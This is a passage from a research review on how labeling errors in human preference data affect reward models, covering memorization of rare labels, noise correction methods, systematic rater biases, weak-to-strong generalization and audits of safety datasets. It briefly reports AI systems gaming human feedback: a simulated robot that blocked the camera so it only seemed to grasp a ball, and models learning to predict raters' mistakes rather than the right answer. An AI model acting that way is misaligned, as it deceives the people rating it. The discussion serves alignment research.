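Memorizing wrong labels therefore raises average error more in common cases. With the same noise rate and the same *w*, the bound is about 10,000 times as high for a case that appears 1,000 times as for one that appears 10 times. This probably exaggerates the contrast, because Liu bounds the expected frequency of the case in future data, which is close to *l*/*n* for common cases. The true ratio is then nearer 100. Even so, an error in the rarer case must do 100 times as much harm to matter equally.

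Liu's result therefore supports the tail view only if rare errors are much more costly or much harder to fix. Fixability can reverse the ranking by itself, as Feldman's example with 50,000 subpopulations illustrates. Suppose labelers flip 20% of the labels at random. The table compares a model that memorizes in Liu's sense with one that follows the majority for each kind of case, using approximate figures calculated from the frequencies in that example:

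| Labels on this kind of case | Share of future cases | Chance that the majority is wrong | Error added by noise if the model memorizes | Error added by noise if the model follows the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 12% | 20% | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 10.4% | 1.0 points | 0.5 points |
| 5 or 6 | 3% | 5.8% | 0.6 points | 0.2 points |
| 7 or more | 62% | 3.3% or less | 12.4 points | 0.2 points |

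The remaining future cases never appeared in training, so noise makes no difference to them here. If the model memorizes, about three quarters of the damage falls on cases with seven or more labels. If it follows the majority label, the total damage drops from about 17 points to 3.4, and about three quarters of what remains falls on cases with one or two labels. These rarest cases are no worse off, but their share of the damage rises because averaging removes most of the damage to common cases.

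This calculation uses the same flip rate for common and rare cases. Liu notes that rare cases may have higher flip rates because people find them harder to recognize, which would strengthen the argument that label noise does most harm there.

### Corrections that are less reliable in the tail

A standard remedy called loss correction uses a known flip rate to undo the effect of noise on average. If a share *q* of the labels on some kind of case are right and the flip rate is *e*, correction has the same effect as training on labels of which a share

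$$\frac{q-e}{1-2e}$$

are right, with results below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. Correction therefore strengthens whichever answer has the majority. At a flip rate of 20%, a case with two right labels out of three goes from 67% right to 78%. If only one of the three is right, it goes from 33% to 22%.

Liu proves that correction beats memorizing the noisy labels with probability at least

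$$1 - e^{-2l(1/2-e)^2}$$

where the *e* in the exponent is the flip rate. At 20% flips, this guarantees success at least 97% of the time for a case with 20 labels. For cases with few labels, Liu argues that correction makes matters worse with substantial probability. The published formula for that probability is too high when the number of labels is odd, so exact calculations are a better guide. With three labels and 20% flips, correction improves the model's answer 38% of the time, worsens it 10% of the time and otherwise changes nothing.

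In this example, correction reduces the error on average from 20% to about 17%, but it does nothing when there is only a single label. Correction in the tail is thus weak and occasionally harmful, but not harmful overall. Liu also points out that the usual proof that correction is unbiased assumes a model's predictions don't depend on which labels flipped, an assumption that memorization violates.

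Liu also analyzes label smoothing and peer loss. Label smoothing mixes each label with an even split, which pulls predictions toward 50%. It does better than correction when most of the labels on a case are wrong and worse when most are right, so Liu considers it the safer choice for rare cases. Peer loss compares how well the model fits the actual labels with how well it fits randomly reassigned ones. It pushes predictions toward certainty, which helps when there are many labels but can make the model confidently wrong when there are few.

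Experiments confirm that such treatments affect groups differently, but not as this analysis would suggest. In *Fairness Improves Learning from Noisily Labeled Long-Tailed Data*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2023) flipped 20% of the labels in a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class was 100 times the size of its smallest. Label smoothing reduced accuracy to nearly zero on classes where ordinary training scored below 50%, and improved it on the others. Peer loss tended to reduce accuracy on classes where ordinary training did well. If the low-scoring classes were mostly the small ones, as seems likely, label smoothing was worse for rare classes than peer loss.

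With 100 possible labels, mislabeled images from large classes also end up in small ones. If class sizes ranged from 500 images down to 5 in the usual exponential pattern, each class would receive about 20 mislabeled images, and most of the images labeled as the smallest class would belong elsewhere. A flipped preference label reverses the order of two responses but leaves the prompt unchanged, so it can't mix common cases in with rare ones. The harm to rare cases may therefore be smaller in preference data than image experiments suggest.

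In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues divided a noisy, long-tailed version of CIFAR-10 into groups of similar images and removed small groups one at a time. For the groups they illustrate, removal changed test accuracy more when the labels were noisy than when they were clean. When they combined some existing methods with a penalty for differences in accuracy between groups, results improved both in the tail and overall.

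Even when correcting for label noise restores average accuracy, nobody knows which individual predictions to trust. In *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise*, Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on five clinical datasets after changing 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive labels to negative. They counted the predictions that a person would misjudge as right or wrong when checking them against the noisy labels. On a patient mortality dataset with 40% of positive labels flipped, correction lowered a logistic regression model's error rate from 33.2% to 19.4%, but the share of misjudged predictions stayed at 19.5%.

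That share can't improve without better labels, because checking a model against a wrong label gives the wrong result however the model was trained. This is true of both common and rare cases, but a developer can estimate the error rate in a common case from many examples, and may have only one label to check against in a rare case.

### Whether reward models memorize their labels

The main reply to the tail view is that pretraining gives large language models features that many situations share, so they don't learn each kind of case separately. A model may recognize a request about an obscure poison from what it has learned about familiar ones. Developers also often train reward models for only one or two passes over the data (epochs), which leaves less opportunity to memorize it. For example, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes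 reward models trained for two epochs from small base models and one epoch from a larger one.

One of Feldman and Zhang's experiments seems to support this reply. They retrained only the last layer of a trained network on random subsets of CIFAR-100. Only 38 examples then had memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. But the earlier layers had already learned from the full training set, including its labels, and Feldman and Zhang concluded that most of the memorization happens in those layers. Freezing the earlier layers should therefore limit memorization only if they weren't trained on the same labels. Pretrained layers usually meet that condition, but developers often adjust them while training the reward model.

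Short training doesn't rule out memorization either. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model, describes reward models that memorized so heavily that their performance collapsed in a second epoch on the same data. The developers therefore trained for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality examples before moving to about 350,000 better ones. The collapse suggests that a model can already retain a lot about individual labels after a single pass.

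Other reward models have tolerated more repetition of their training data. Those in *Beyond Binary Preferences* trained for five epochs and still performed fairly well with half of their labels randomized. Their score on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, was 0.629, compared with 0.452 when every label was random. These scores don't separate rare cases from common ones.

Pan and colleagues argue in both *CleanRM* and their paper on optimal transport that ordinary training forces reward models to memorize noise. Their proof splits the expected loss for each example into a part that favors the true label and a part that favors the wrong one, weighted by the flip rate. When the flip rate is high, the part that favors the wrong label dominates. The proof soundly explains how a model learns the wrong answer, but it doesn't establish memorization in Feldman's sense. If labelers usually err on some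 kind of pair, a model can learn the error as a general rule and apply it to pairs it has never seen.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* They trained reward models based on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 25 overlapping subsets of PRISM and of a second dataset of human preferences. Each pair was in 20 subsets and missing from 5, so they could compare predictions from models that had trained on the pair with predictions from models that hadn't. Highly memorized pairs were rare, and the models could predict most labels without training on the pair. A smaller set of runs with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

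Memorization was also strongest on easy pairs, where people had expressed a large preference for one response. An efficient learner would reserve it for the hardest cases. The pattern may be partly because the training objective for PRISM took the size of the preference into account. The models did memorize one kind of exception. They learned to favor the style of certain chatbots, then memorized the pairs in which a usually less popular chatbot had won.

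These findings weaken the claim that reward models memorize most of their rare labels. But Verhoeven and colleagues didn't identify which labels were wrong or measure how rare each situation was. They also used a training method that updates relatively few parameters, which may limit memorization.

If a reward model doesn't memorize a rare label, it must rely on patterns from common cases, and the effect of noise depends on whether those patterns are right. Suppose they make the model 90% confident in the better response. One wrong label, weighed correctly for a 20% flip rate, lowers that to 69%, so the model still prefers the better response. Now suppose the patterns are wrong and make the model only 10% confident in the better response. At the same flip rate, it takes two correct labels to change the model's preference, since the first raises its confidence to 31% and the second to 64%.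 At a 2% flip rate, one correct label is enough, raising it to 84%. Noise in rare labels therefore matters most when the model needs those labels to override a pattern from common cases.

Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models relied too heavily on simple cues when judging unfamiliar pairs. One of these cues was whether a response complied with the request. This can matter for safety because the cue favors the wrong response when a dangerous request resembles an ordinary one.

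## The case that systematic errors matter more than rarity

Suppose two companies each get 20% of their preference labels wrong. At the first, careless labelers each misclick on a random fifth of the pairs. At the second, careful labelers share a misconception, so they all get the same fifth wrong. If each company collects 21 labels on every kind of case and takes the majority, the result is wrong about 0.1% of the time at the first company and 20% of the time at the second. Collecting more labels would reduce the first company's errors but not the second's. On this view, the damage depends on whether labelers make the same mistakes and on which cases, and much less on how rare a case is.

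Real labelers are somewhere in between. If the errors of any two labelers have correlation ρ, averaging *n* labels reduces random variation only as much as averaging

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones would. With ρ = 0.2, 21 labels are worth about 4 independent labels, and no number of labels is worth more than 5.

### Two possible labels leave less room for error

Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, calculated how much noise an ideal classifier can absorb. Such a classifier picks the most common recorded label for each input. With *c* classes and uniform noise at rate ε, a clear-cut example keeps its correct label with probability 1 − ε, and each of the *c* − 1 wrong labels appears with probability ε/(*c* − 1). The correct label stays the most common as long as

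$$1-\varepsilon > \frac{\varepsilon}{c-1}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \varepsilon < \frac{c-1}{c}$$

With ten classes, the classifier tolerates noise up to 90%, because the errors are spread across nine wrong labels and none becomes more common than the right one. Class-dependent noise can lower this limit. If the errors for each class are split evenly among *s* wrong labels, the limit is *s*/(*s* + 1), or 50% when they all go to one label.

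| Number of possible labels | Limit if errors spread evenly | Limit if errors all go to one wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 50% |

A preference pair has only two possible labels, so the top row always applies, and the well-known results on image classifiers are less reassuring for preference data than they seem. Rolnick and colleagues' digit classifier did well with 100 random labels for every clean one, but it had ten classes. Mixing 100 random labels with every clean preference label would give a flip rate of 49.5%. By the inverse-square rule, a developer would then need about 10,000 times as many labels as with clean data.

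### Errors on clear cases do more harm than errors on close ones

These limits assume that the flip rate is the same for every example in a class. When it varies with content, some kinds of cases can exceed the limit even if the overall rate is low. If labelers get 52% of the labels wrong on 19% of clear-cut cases and none wrong elsewhere, the overall rate is just under 10%, but that is enough to make a classifier get all of that 19% wrong.

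Oyen and colleagues tested how much the location of errors matters. They generated points on a plane in up to ten overlapping clusters, with 100 training examples per cluster, and trained a small neural network to tell the clusters apart. They varied which points had wrong labels but kept the overall noise rate fixed. One type of noise mostly affected ambiguous points near the border between two clusters. Another mostly affected the clearest points, those far from any border, and gave each the label of the most likely wrong cluster.

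Noise on the clearest points did the most damage and significantly lowered accuracy even at overall rates of 10% and 20%. In the paper's analysis, a concentration of wrong labels on clear points creates a new decision boundary in the wrong place, while wrong labels on ambiguous points blur a boundary that was already uncertain. The abstract describes the harmful noise as targeting decision boundaries, which could be misread to mean that ambiguous cases are the problem.

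Mistakes on close pairs lower accuracy less than mistakes on clear ones. If 55% of intended labels favor response A, a model that picks B still matches 45% of them, so the mistake lowers its accuracy on such pairs by 10 percentage points. If every intended label favors A, picking B lowers accuracy by 100 points. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that noise aimed at close preference pairs did no more harm than uniform noise.

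Labelers may often get a case wrong even when it is clear under the intended standard, because it may not be clear to them. A pharmacist may see at once that one of two answers recommends a fatal dose, while most people without that training prefer that answer because it is better written.

The evidence for harm at low noise rates is narrow, since it comes from tiny artificial datasets with noise designed to be as damaging as possible. In tests on CIFAR-10 photographs, Oyen and colleagues used a different kind of content-dependent noise, which swapped labels between images that looked alike. They compared it with class-dependent noise using four training methods meant to resist wrong labels. At 20% noise, accuracy differed by no more than about 2 percentage points between the two kinds of noise for every method.

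The results at higher rates depended on how many wrong classes the labels could move to. At 40% noise spread over two wrong classes, content-dependent noise was worse for all four methods, and accuracy for one of them fell from 86% to 78%. At 60% noise with one wrong class, the closest match to preference labels, content-dependent noise was less harmful for all four. When the overall rate is above one half, evenly spread errors leave every case with mostly wrong labels, so concentrating the errors can help by leaving some cases with mostly correct ones. Concentration is harmful when it pushes particular cases past one half.

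### Yudkowsky's claim about human raters

None of this shows that human labelers make errors of the damaging kind, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that they do in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). Item 20 describes the mistakes of human raters as "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". He argues that a model that learns faithfully from human feedback will learn these errors too, because predicting what people will say as well as possible includes predicting their mistakes. Yudkowsky adds that perfectly maximizing the rewards people assign would kill those people.

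The last step depends on what happens when a powerful system pursues a flawed reward. The earlier steps are about learning, and they reverse the usual argument for collecting more data. Random errors have no pattern, so a model can reproduce them only by memorizing each one individually. But if labelers who can't check the facts always choose the more confident answer, a single rule accounts for thousands of wrong labels, and a better model trained on more data should learn that rule sooner.

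A rule also applies to cases nobody labeled. Preferring the confident answer may do little harm on trivia questions, which are common, but a great deal on a question about an unusual drug interaction. The model's failure on the drug question would then come from labels on ordinary pairs, and it could happen even if no labels about drugs were wrong.

### A dispute over what the digit experiment shows

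*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024) is a dialogue between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Simplicia objects that a network can learn handwritten digits from 20 noisy labels for every correct one, provided the correct label is slightly more common than any wrong one. She asks why biased human ratings wouldn't also cause a small loss of performance instead of a catastrophe. The dialogue ends before Doomimir fully answers, but readers discussed the question in the comments.

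A critic of item 20 raised Simplicia's objection, noting that networks still learned well when the wrong labels were biased toward particular digits. A defender replied that Rolnick and colleagues never made a wrong label more common than the right one. At their most biased setting, the leading wrong digit was as common as the right one, and accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%. Item 20 includes cases where people usually choose the wrong answer, and the defender argued that if the experiment implies anything about those cases, it is that a network will learn the wrong answer. The defender also thought the experiment wasn't very relevant to either side.

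The critic answered that this made item 20 too easy to defend. Labeling a 1 as a 7 a fifth of the time is also a regular, describable error. If such errors were as dangerous as Yudkowsky suggests, accuracy should have fallen noticeably well before they formed a majority.

The defender responded by pointing to how researchers measure accuracy. A network trained on those labels should learn to give "7" a probability of about 20% when shown a 1, so it does learn the error. But accuracy counts only the network's top guess, so it should stay nearly flat until the wrong label is as common as the correct one, then drop to about half, and fall to nearly zero once the wrong label is more common.

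A further reply pointed out that the measured curves aren't flat. In one graph, accuracy declined well before any wrong label became as common as the correct one, even when the score counted the top five guesses. Another comment asked whether a shortage of data could explain the decline, and it probably can. With limited data, errors increase gradually before that threshold and still predominate beyond it.

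The defender's reading of the digit experiment is better, since the experiment doesn't include a case where a wrong label outnumbers the correct one. But the critic is right that even a perfectly systematic error can do little damage to the model's top choice if most labels are correct.

In preference training, a small increase in how often labelers err on a kind of case can reverse the model's behavior if it pushes the error rate past one half. On a clear-cut pair with a flip rate of 45%, the Bradley-Terry loss gives the better response a lead of 0.2 points. At 55%, it gives the worse response the same lead. The learned scores have barely moved, but a language model that starts with even odds and has a weak penalty for drifting from its starting point (β = 0.1) goes from favoring the better response by about 7 to 1 to favoring the worse one by about 7 to 1.

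### Predicting the rater or judging the answer

The commenters also disagreed about what kind of rule a model learns from human labels. The dialogue's author cited a distinction that the AI researcher Paul Christiano drew in 2015. A system that labels videos might predict what a person would call each one, or work out what the video shows. The two methods give the same answers on ordinary videos, but they could differ on a video that contains only a written offer of $100 to anyone who labels it an apple. A system that predicts people's labels might answer "apple".

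The dialogue's author thought that current language models were closer to working things out for themselves. They get most of their abilities from predicting text, and training on human feedback adjusts them only slightly. The opposing argument was that pretraining makes the problem worse, because a model trained on much of the internet has learned a lot about how people misjudge things. The example given was a simulated robot trained on human ratings to grasp a ball. It learned to place its hand between the ball and the camera, so that it seemed to be holding the ball.

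The author replied that the robot had learned entirely through reinforcement, without the starting point that pretraining gives a language model. That difference is real, but it doesn't settle the matter. Knowing the right answer and knowing what raters will reward both help predict labels, and they lead to different predictions only on the pairs that raters get wrong. If a dataset contains many such pairs with the same kind of mistake, predicting what raters will reward fits the data better than predicting the right answer.

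Another commenter objected to using accuracy as the measure. Ninety percent is far too low for a powerful system that acts a vast number of times. Even if each action had only a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious error, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in 1,000 actions would be 63%. Someone replied that a system able to reflect on its decisions might notice and correct one that was out of character, so its errors wouldn't be independent. Reflection would help less with systematic errors, because a mistake that follows from a consistent rule wouldn't look out of character.

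### Strong models trained by weak ones

Both sides also cited experiments that OpenAI published in 2023 on whether a capable model copies the mistakes of a less capable supervisor. The researchers used a small language model in place of a fallible human. They trained it on a task, had it label new examples, and then trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. They compared the student with its weak supervisor and with a large model trained on correct labels.

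The students usually did better than their supervisors, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization. The proposed explanation is that a strong pretrained model already represents the task well internally, so the weak labels only have to indicate which of the things it knows is wanted.

For the question-answering and other text tasks, the defender of item 20 estimated from the published graphs how often students copied mistakes. Each question had two possible answers, and the estimate used a student of middling size:

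| Weak supervisor's label | Share of questions | Student agrees with it | Questions the student gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 90% | 6% |
| Wrong | 40% | 70% | 28% |

By this estimate, the student was wrong on 34% of questions and the supervisor on 40%. On 28% of all questions, the student gave the supervisor's wrong answer. The defender concluded that copying the supervisor's errors was already the main obstacle to better performance.

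A reply showed that the last step doesn't follow, because it assumes that the student would have answered every one of those questions correctly if it hadn't learned from the supervisor's mistakes. Some questions are hard, and two similar models tend to get the same ones wrong even when both train on correct labels. If a large model trained on correct labels still missed 30% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong, 12 of the 28 points would be ordinary mistakes and only 16 would be due to copying. The graphs of agreement can't separate the two because they leave out the large model trained on correct labels.

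The critic also pointed out that larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often. Item 20 seems to predict the opposite, because if better models were always better at learning regular errors, the largest students should have copied the most mistakes.

However, OpenAI's researchers also tested artificial supervisors whose mistakes varied in predictability, and students copied the mistakes far more when they were easy to predict. This probably explains much of the disagreement. Whether an error is systematic depends partly on the learner. Even if a small model would make the same mistakes every time, they may look like scattered noise to a larger model, which can then average them out. Human mistakes may be easier to copy, since large language models are trained on a great deal of human writing and can represent common human biases.

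The results for preference data were also weaker. On the comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, student models typically closed only about a tenth of the gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels. Of these tests, this one is the closest to training a reward model, so the better results on other text tasks are a poor guide to how far a reward model can outperform its labelers.

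The research group EleutherAI later repeated the experiment with two openly available models, Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B, and found weak-to-strong generalization consistently across 21 text datasets. Most of the changes the group tried didn't improve it. Only an extra training term that reinforces the student's own confident answers showed some sign of consistent benefit. Such a term can help the student avoid copying a supervisor's mistake, but it would also strengthen a mistake the student already makes confidently.

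Theory suggests that the effect isn't specific to large language models. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) proved that it can occur in simple two-layer networks in which only the top layer learns. A student with many more units than its teacher can outperform it after training only on the teacher's labels, provided that training stops before the student learns to reproduce the teacher's errors. Even then, the student can surpass the teacher only by a limited amount. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2025) studies labels that are barely better than guesses. In its simplified model, the student either succeeds or ends up guessing at random, depending on the conditions.

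One of the forum commenters had also expected early stopping to prevent performance from getting worse as students grew, at least on typical tasks. But the commenter thought performance might level off, and that the outcome would depend on whether models learn the task faster than they learn the supervisor's errors. That seems the right question to ask about preference data. A short training run helps if the model learns the intended standard before the labelers' biases, but not if a bias is the easiest thing to learn, as a preference for long or confident answers might be.

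### Which errors more data removes

When labels are the model's main evidence about a kind of case, more labels average out random errors but reinforce systematic ones. Rarity therefore makes random errors more dangerous, as the tail view holds, but slightly protects against systematic ones, since a small sample sometimes has a correct majority by luck. If labelers are wrong 70% of the time, the majority is correct in 22% of samples of three labels but in only 1% of samples of 31. If labelers make the same systematic error in a common case and a rare one, the error does more harm in the common case, because that case comes up more often and the model learns the wrong answer more reliably. The rare case matters more only if an error there is much more harmful, or if labelers are more likely to share a misconception about it.

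A pretrained model can do better than these figures suggest when pretraining has given it good evidence and the labelers' mistakes resemble random noise. But if a mistake follows a simple rule, the model can do worse, because it will carry the rule from common pairs into rare ones. A few correct labels on the rare case may then not override the rule, and thousands more ordinary pairs from the same labelers would strengthen it.

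Different information helps against systematic errors, such as a reference source that labelers can check or a judge with different training. But the usual quality checks can lead a developer away from these sources. Two of the careless labelers in the opening example would agree on 68% of pairs, while two of the misinformed ones would agree on all of them. A developer who chose the company with the higher agreement would therefore buy the misinformed labels, whose errors can't be fixed by averaging.

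## Where labeling errors fall in real preference data

In *CleanRM*, Pan and colleagues argue that noise varies from one pair to the next, but that the amount generally can't be determined from the noisy labels alone. They support the claim about variation by contrasting two example pairs, the rescheduled meeting and the choice between practical help and sympathy, but they don't measure error rates for either kind. Measuring them requires a second check on each label. Researchers have used statistical software, a new panel of people, an AI judge, and the same labeler on another occasion. The results differ widely, partly because each method counts something different as an error.

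### Estimates of the overall error rate

In their paper on optimal transport, Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a program that searches for mislabeled data, on five public datasets:

| Dataset | Who labeled it | Entries | Share flagged as possibly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| UltraFeedback | An AI model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
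| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |

Cleanlab checks labels against a model's predictions, using the probability the model gives each possible label for an entry it didn't train on. The threshold for each label is the model's average probability for that label among the entries that carry it. An entry labeled "bad" looks suspicious if its probability of being "good" exceeds the threshold for "good". When the model separates good from bad well, the thresholds are high and few correct labels look suspicious. But if it can barely distinguish them, both thresholds are near 50%, and Cleanlab could flag close to half of the entries even if every label were right.

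The format of the data probably explains much of the gap in the table. The three datasets with low figures contain ratings of single responses, which Pan and colleagues divided into high and low. HH-RLHF and SHP contain comparisons, but the method scores one response at a time, so each comparison presumably became two entries, with the chosen response labeled good and the rejected one bad. Those labels are hard to predict even when every comparison is right, since a response that beats a terrible rival may be worse than one that loses to an excellent rival. The 39% for HH-RLHF therefore doesn't measure the share of comparisons in which the wrong response was marked as chosen.

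The low figures are no more reliable as measures of accuracy. If labelers consistently prefer confident wrong answers, the model learns to predict that preference, and Cleanlab may flag the few correct labels as errors. It may also flag a correct but unusual label, such as the only one favoring a refusal among thousands favoring answers to chemistry questions. The method therefore tends to miss systematic errors and overcount errors in rare cases.

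Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) used human judgments as the standard instead in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (earlier titled *How Reliable Is Human Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models?*). Three members of their laboratory relabeled 160 pairs from HH-RLHF, half from its helpfulness data and half from its harmlessness data. Unlike the original labelers, they could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad.

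The majority of the panel preferred the rejected response in 25% of pairs and called both responses bad in another 25%. It failed to reach a majority in under 5%. Among the pairs where the panel picked a winner, then, at least a third had the opposite label in the dataset. That is surprisingly close to Cleanlab's figure, but the sample is small, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points on the 25%. The panel was also a shaky standard. Its members' agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa, was 0.46. Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

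$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p_o* is the observed rate of agreement and *p_e* the rate expected by chance. It equals 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

Yeh and colleagues then examined why the labels were unreliable. Panel members disagreed mainly because they applied different thresholds to the same criterion (37%), used different criteria (29%) or were judging subjective questions (28%). Harmful advice in both responses explained none of these disagreements, but it explained 39% of the pairs in which the panel called both responses bad. In one such pair, a user planning to rob a neighbor asks whether to go late at night, and both responses help with the plan. The original labelers may have seen the harm just as clearly, but they had to choose one response as better.

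Yeh and colleagues break down labeling errors by cause, but they don't report error rates by topic, severity or rarity, or even separately for the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of their sample.

### When the safer response isn't safe

A much larger check comes from Kumar and colleagues, whose standard was the AI model GPT-4o-mini with a written safety policy. It judged 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe, compared with 6.6% in the part of HH-RLHF that consists of single exchanges. Their totals also make it possible to work out how the verdicts combined within pairs:

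| Judge's verdict | PKU-SafeRLHF (43,452 pairs) | HH-RLHF (49,388 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen response is safe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Only the rejected response is safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Both are unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both are safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |

The first two rows contain the pairs in which safety alone should decide the label. About 2% of those pairs are mislabeled in PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with about 19% in HH-RLHF. The most likely reason is that many HH-RLHF labelers chose the more helpful response, as in the pair about Senator Warren's address, while PKU-SafeRLHF has a separate label for the safer response.

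The 19% is lower than the third or more that Yeh and colleagues' panel found across HH-RLHF, so these figures don't suggest that labels are worse where safety is at stake. But the comparison is weak because the judges and the selection of pairs differed. GPT-4o-mini also makes mistakes. When two of the researchers labeled 200 responses to test prompts without seeing its verdicts, they agreed with it on 93%. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, it had passed a response that they considered unsafe. If both responses in a pair are harmful and the judge passes the rejected one but flags the less harmful chosen one, a correct label looks reversed, so the true share of wrong labels could be lower than 19%.

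The third row is the bigger problem for PKU-SafeRLHF. Suppose one response gives detailed burglary advice and the other gives vague advice with a warning. A label favoring the vague one is correct, and training on it raises the score of vague advice relative to detailed advice. But neither response is a refusal, so the label gives no direct evidence about how to score refusals. Training on the pair raises the score of refusals too if the model learns that less detail is better, but not if it learns that a warning makes burglary advice acceptable.

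More labels of this kind wouldn't help, even if they were all accurate. Kumar and colleagues instead kept only the pairs in which the chosen response was safe and the rejected one unsafe. That left 6,962 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 3,969 from HH-RLHF, about 12% of the combined data. Most of the discarded pairs were correctly labeled as comparisons but unsuitable for teaching a model when to refuse.

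### Raters who contradict themselves

Comparing people's answers with their own earlier ones can also expose careless judgments, though not mistakes that a person makes every time. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that ratings of two responses conflicted with a direct ranking of them in 60% of comparisons, for both human and AI labelers. Random conflicts would do limited damage, but the findings of Ghafouri and colleagues about harm ratings suggest that these conflicts aren't random.

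Ghafouri and colleagues found a 13-point gap in mean harm score between the less and more consistent halves of the raters, and a correlation of −0.65 between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score. Inconsistent raters tended to rate prompts as less harmful. If their errors had averaged out to zero, the two halves would have had about the same mean.

Carelessness might still be the cause. Someone who answers at random on a scale from 0 to 100 averages about 50. If a prompt deserves 80 and a rater answers at random 40% of the time, that rater's average is 68, 12 points too low. Random answers to questions about serious harm therefore push scores on a bounded scale in one direction. In a comparison of two responses, random answers shrink the majority but don't reverse it, so the same carelessness does less damage.

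The scale may also exaggerate the link between consistency and strictness. A rater who gives every dangerous prompt 100 never contradicts an earlier answer, while one who uses the whole range can easily give the same prompt slightly different scores. Consistent raters aren't necessarily more accurate, and Ghafouri and colleagues had no independent rating of each prompt's harmfulness to check them against.

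For the same reason, the share of majority verdicts that changed when the most inconsistent raters were removed, 18.6%, shows how many verdicts depended on the choice of raters and isn't an error rate. The figure represents about 28 of the 150 prompts in *PluriHarms* (2026), which were rated by 100 people. *PluriHarms* deliberately used prompts on which people disagree, so verdicts on more typical prompts should be more stable.

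Wording also affected the ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's scores on seven pairs of similar prompts. In three pairs, the prompts meant the same thing, yet 16.7% of the time a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. In the other four, one prompt was more harmful, yet 7.9% of the time people scored it more than 15 points below the milder one. The reactor prompt that one rater scored 0 asked for a plan to maximize power output while suppressing automatic shutdown, which suggests that technical wording can keep raters from noticing even a potentially catastrophic request.

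### Obvious harms and hidden ones

A common-sense objection to the view that label noise matters most for rare, high-stakes behaviors is that the worst requests may be the easiest to label, because hardly any labeler would hesitate over a request for help hurting a child. If so, errors would be concentrated in mild or debatable cases, where they do less harm.

Several studies of safety labels support this, although most cover single prompts or responses. They also measure agreement between labelers, which would not reveal a mistake the labelers share. In *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, two annotators agreed on whether a prompt was harmful in 94.4% of 500 cases, with a kappa of 0.82. Kappa was only 0.55 in *Paved with True Intents* (2026), which deliberately collected borderline prompts that a strong safety classifier had misclassified. Even there, annotators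 who disagreed were usually one step apart on a four-point scale. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in ratings of model responses. Most disagreements were between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful", and almost nobody rated a response harmless when someone else rated it extremely harmful.

AI labelers also disagree with each other. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of AI models gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of the samples from BeaverTails, another safety dataset, even when both models came from the same family.

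But agreement doesn't rise steadily with severity. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined HateXplain, a collection of social media posts, and found that annotators disagreed on 35.5% of the test posts that the majority called normal, 67.9% of those it called offensive and 50.5% of those it called hate speech. The middle category had the most disagreement, as the objection predicts, but annotators disagreed more often on hate speech than on normal posts. Many of the disputes were about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, so a label could be wrong about the degree of harm but still mark the post as harmful.

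In *DisaBench* (2026), which tests models for harms to disabled people, annotators agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping. They agreed least about pity (kappa 0.09) and erasure (kappa 0.18), yet they gave the erasure prompts some of the highest harm ratings of any category. This is weak evidence, because there were only ten erasure prompts and kappa can be low when nearly all ratings are high. But it suggests that a harm can be hard to label consistently even when the people it affects consider it serious.

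Comparisons with expert judgment are similarly mixed. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared an AI judge with two human annotators on simulated counseling sessions. The AI caught 95.2% of the responses that both annotators considered harmful, but its kappa against the annotators was only 0.33 to 0.39. The high detection rate is partly circular, because selecting only responses that both annotators considered harmful removes the ones where harm was hard to see.

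Where labeling errors fall seems to depend on whether the harm is visible to the labeler. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined 91 conversations on which human and AI majorities disagreed about the user's intent. It found that people flagged alarming language, such as death threats with no identifiable target, without applying the written rule, which led them to err toward caution. Relying on surface features can also lead labelers to miss a harmful request when it uses calm, technical language, as the reactor prompts did.

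Factual mistakes are another kind of hidden harm. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that preference scores give too little weight to factual accuracy, and that an assertive tone distorts how many errors people perceive in a response. A mistake in a recommended drug dose could be fatal, while one in a film recommendation is a nuisance, but a labeler without medical training may miss either one.

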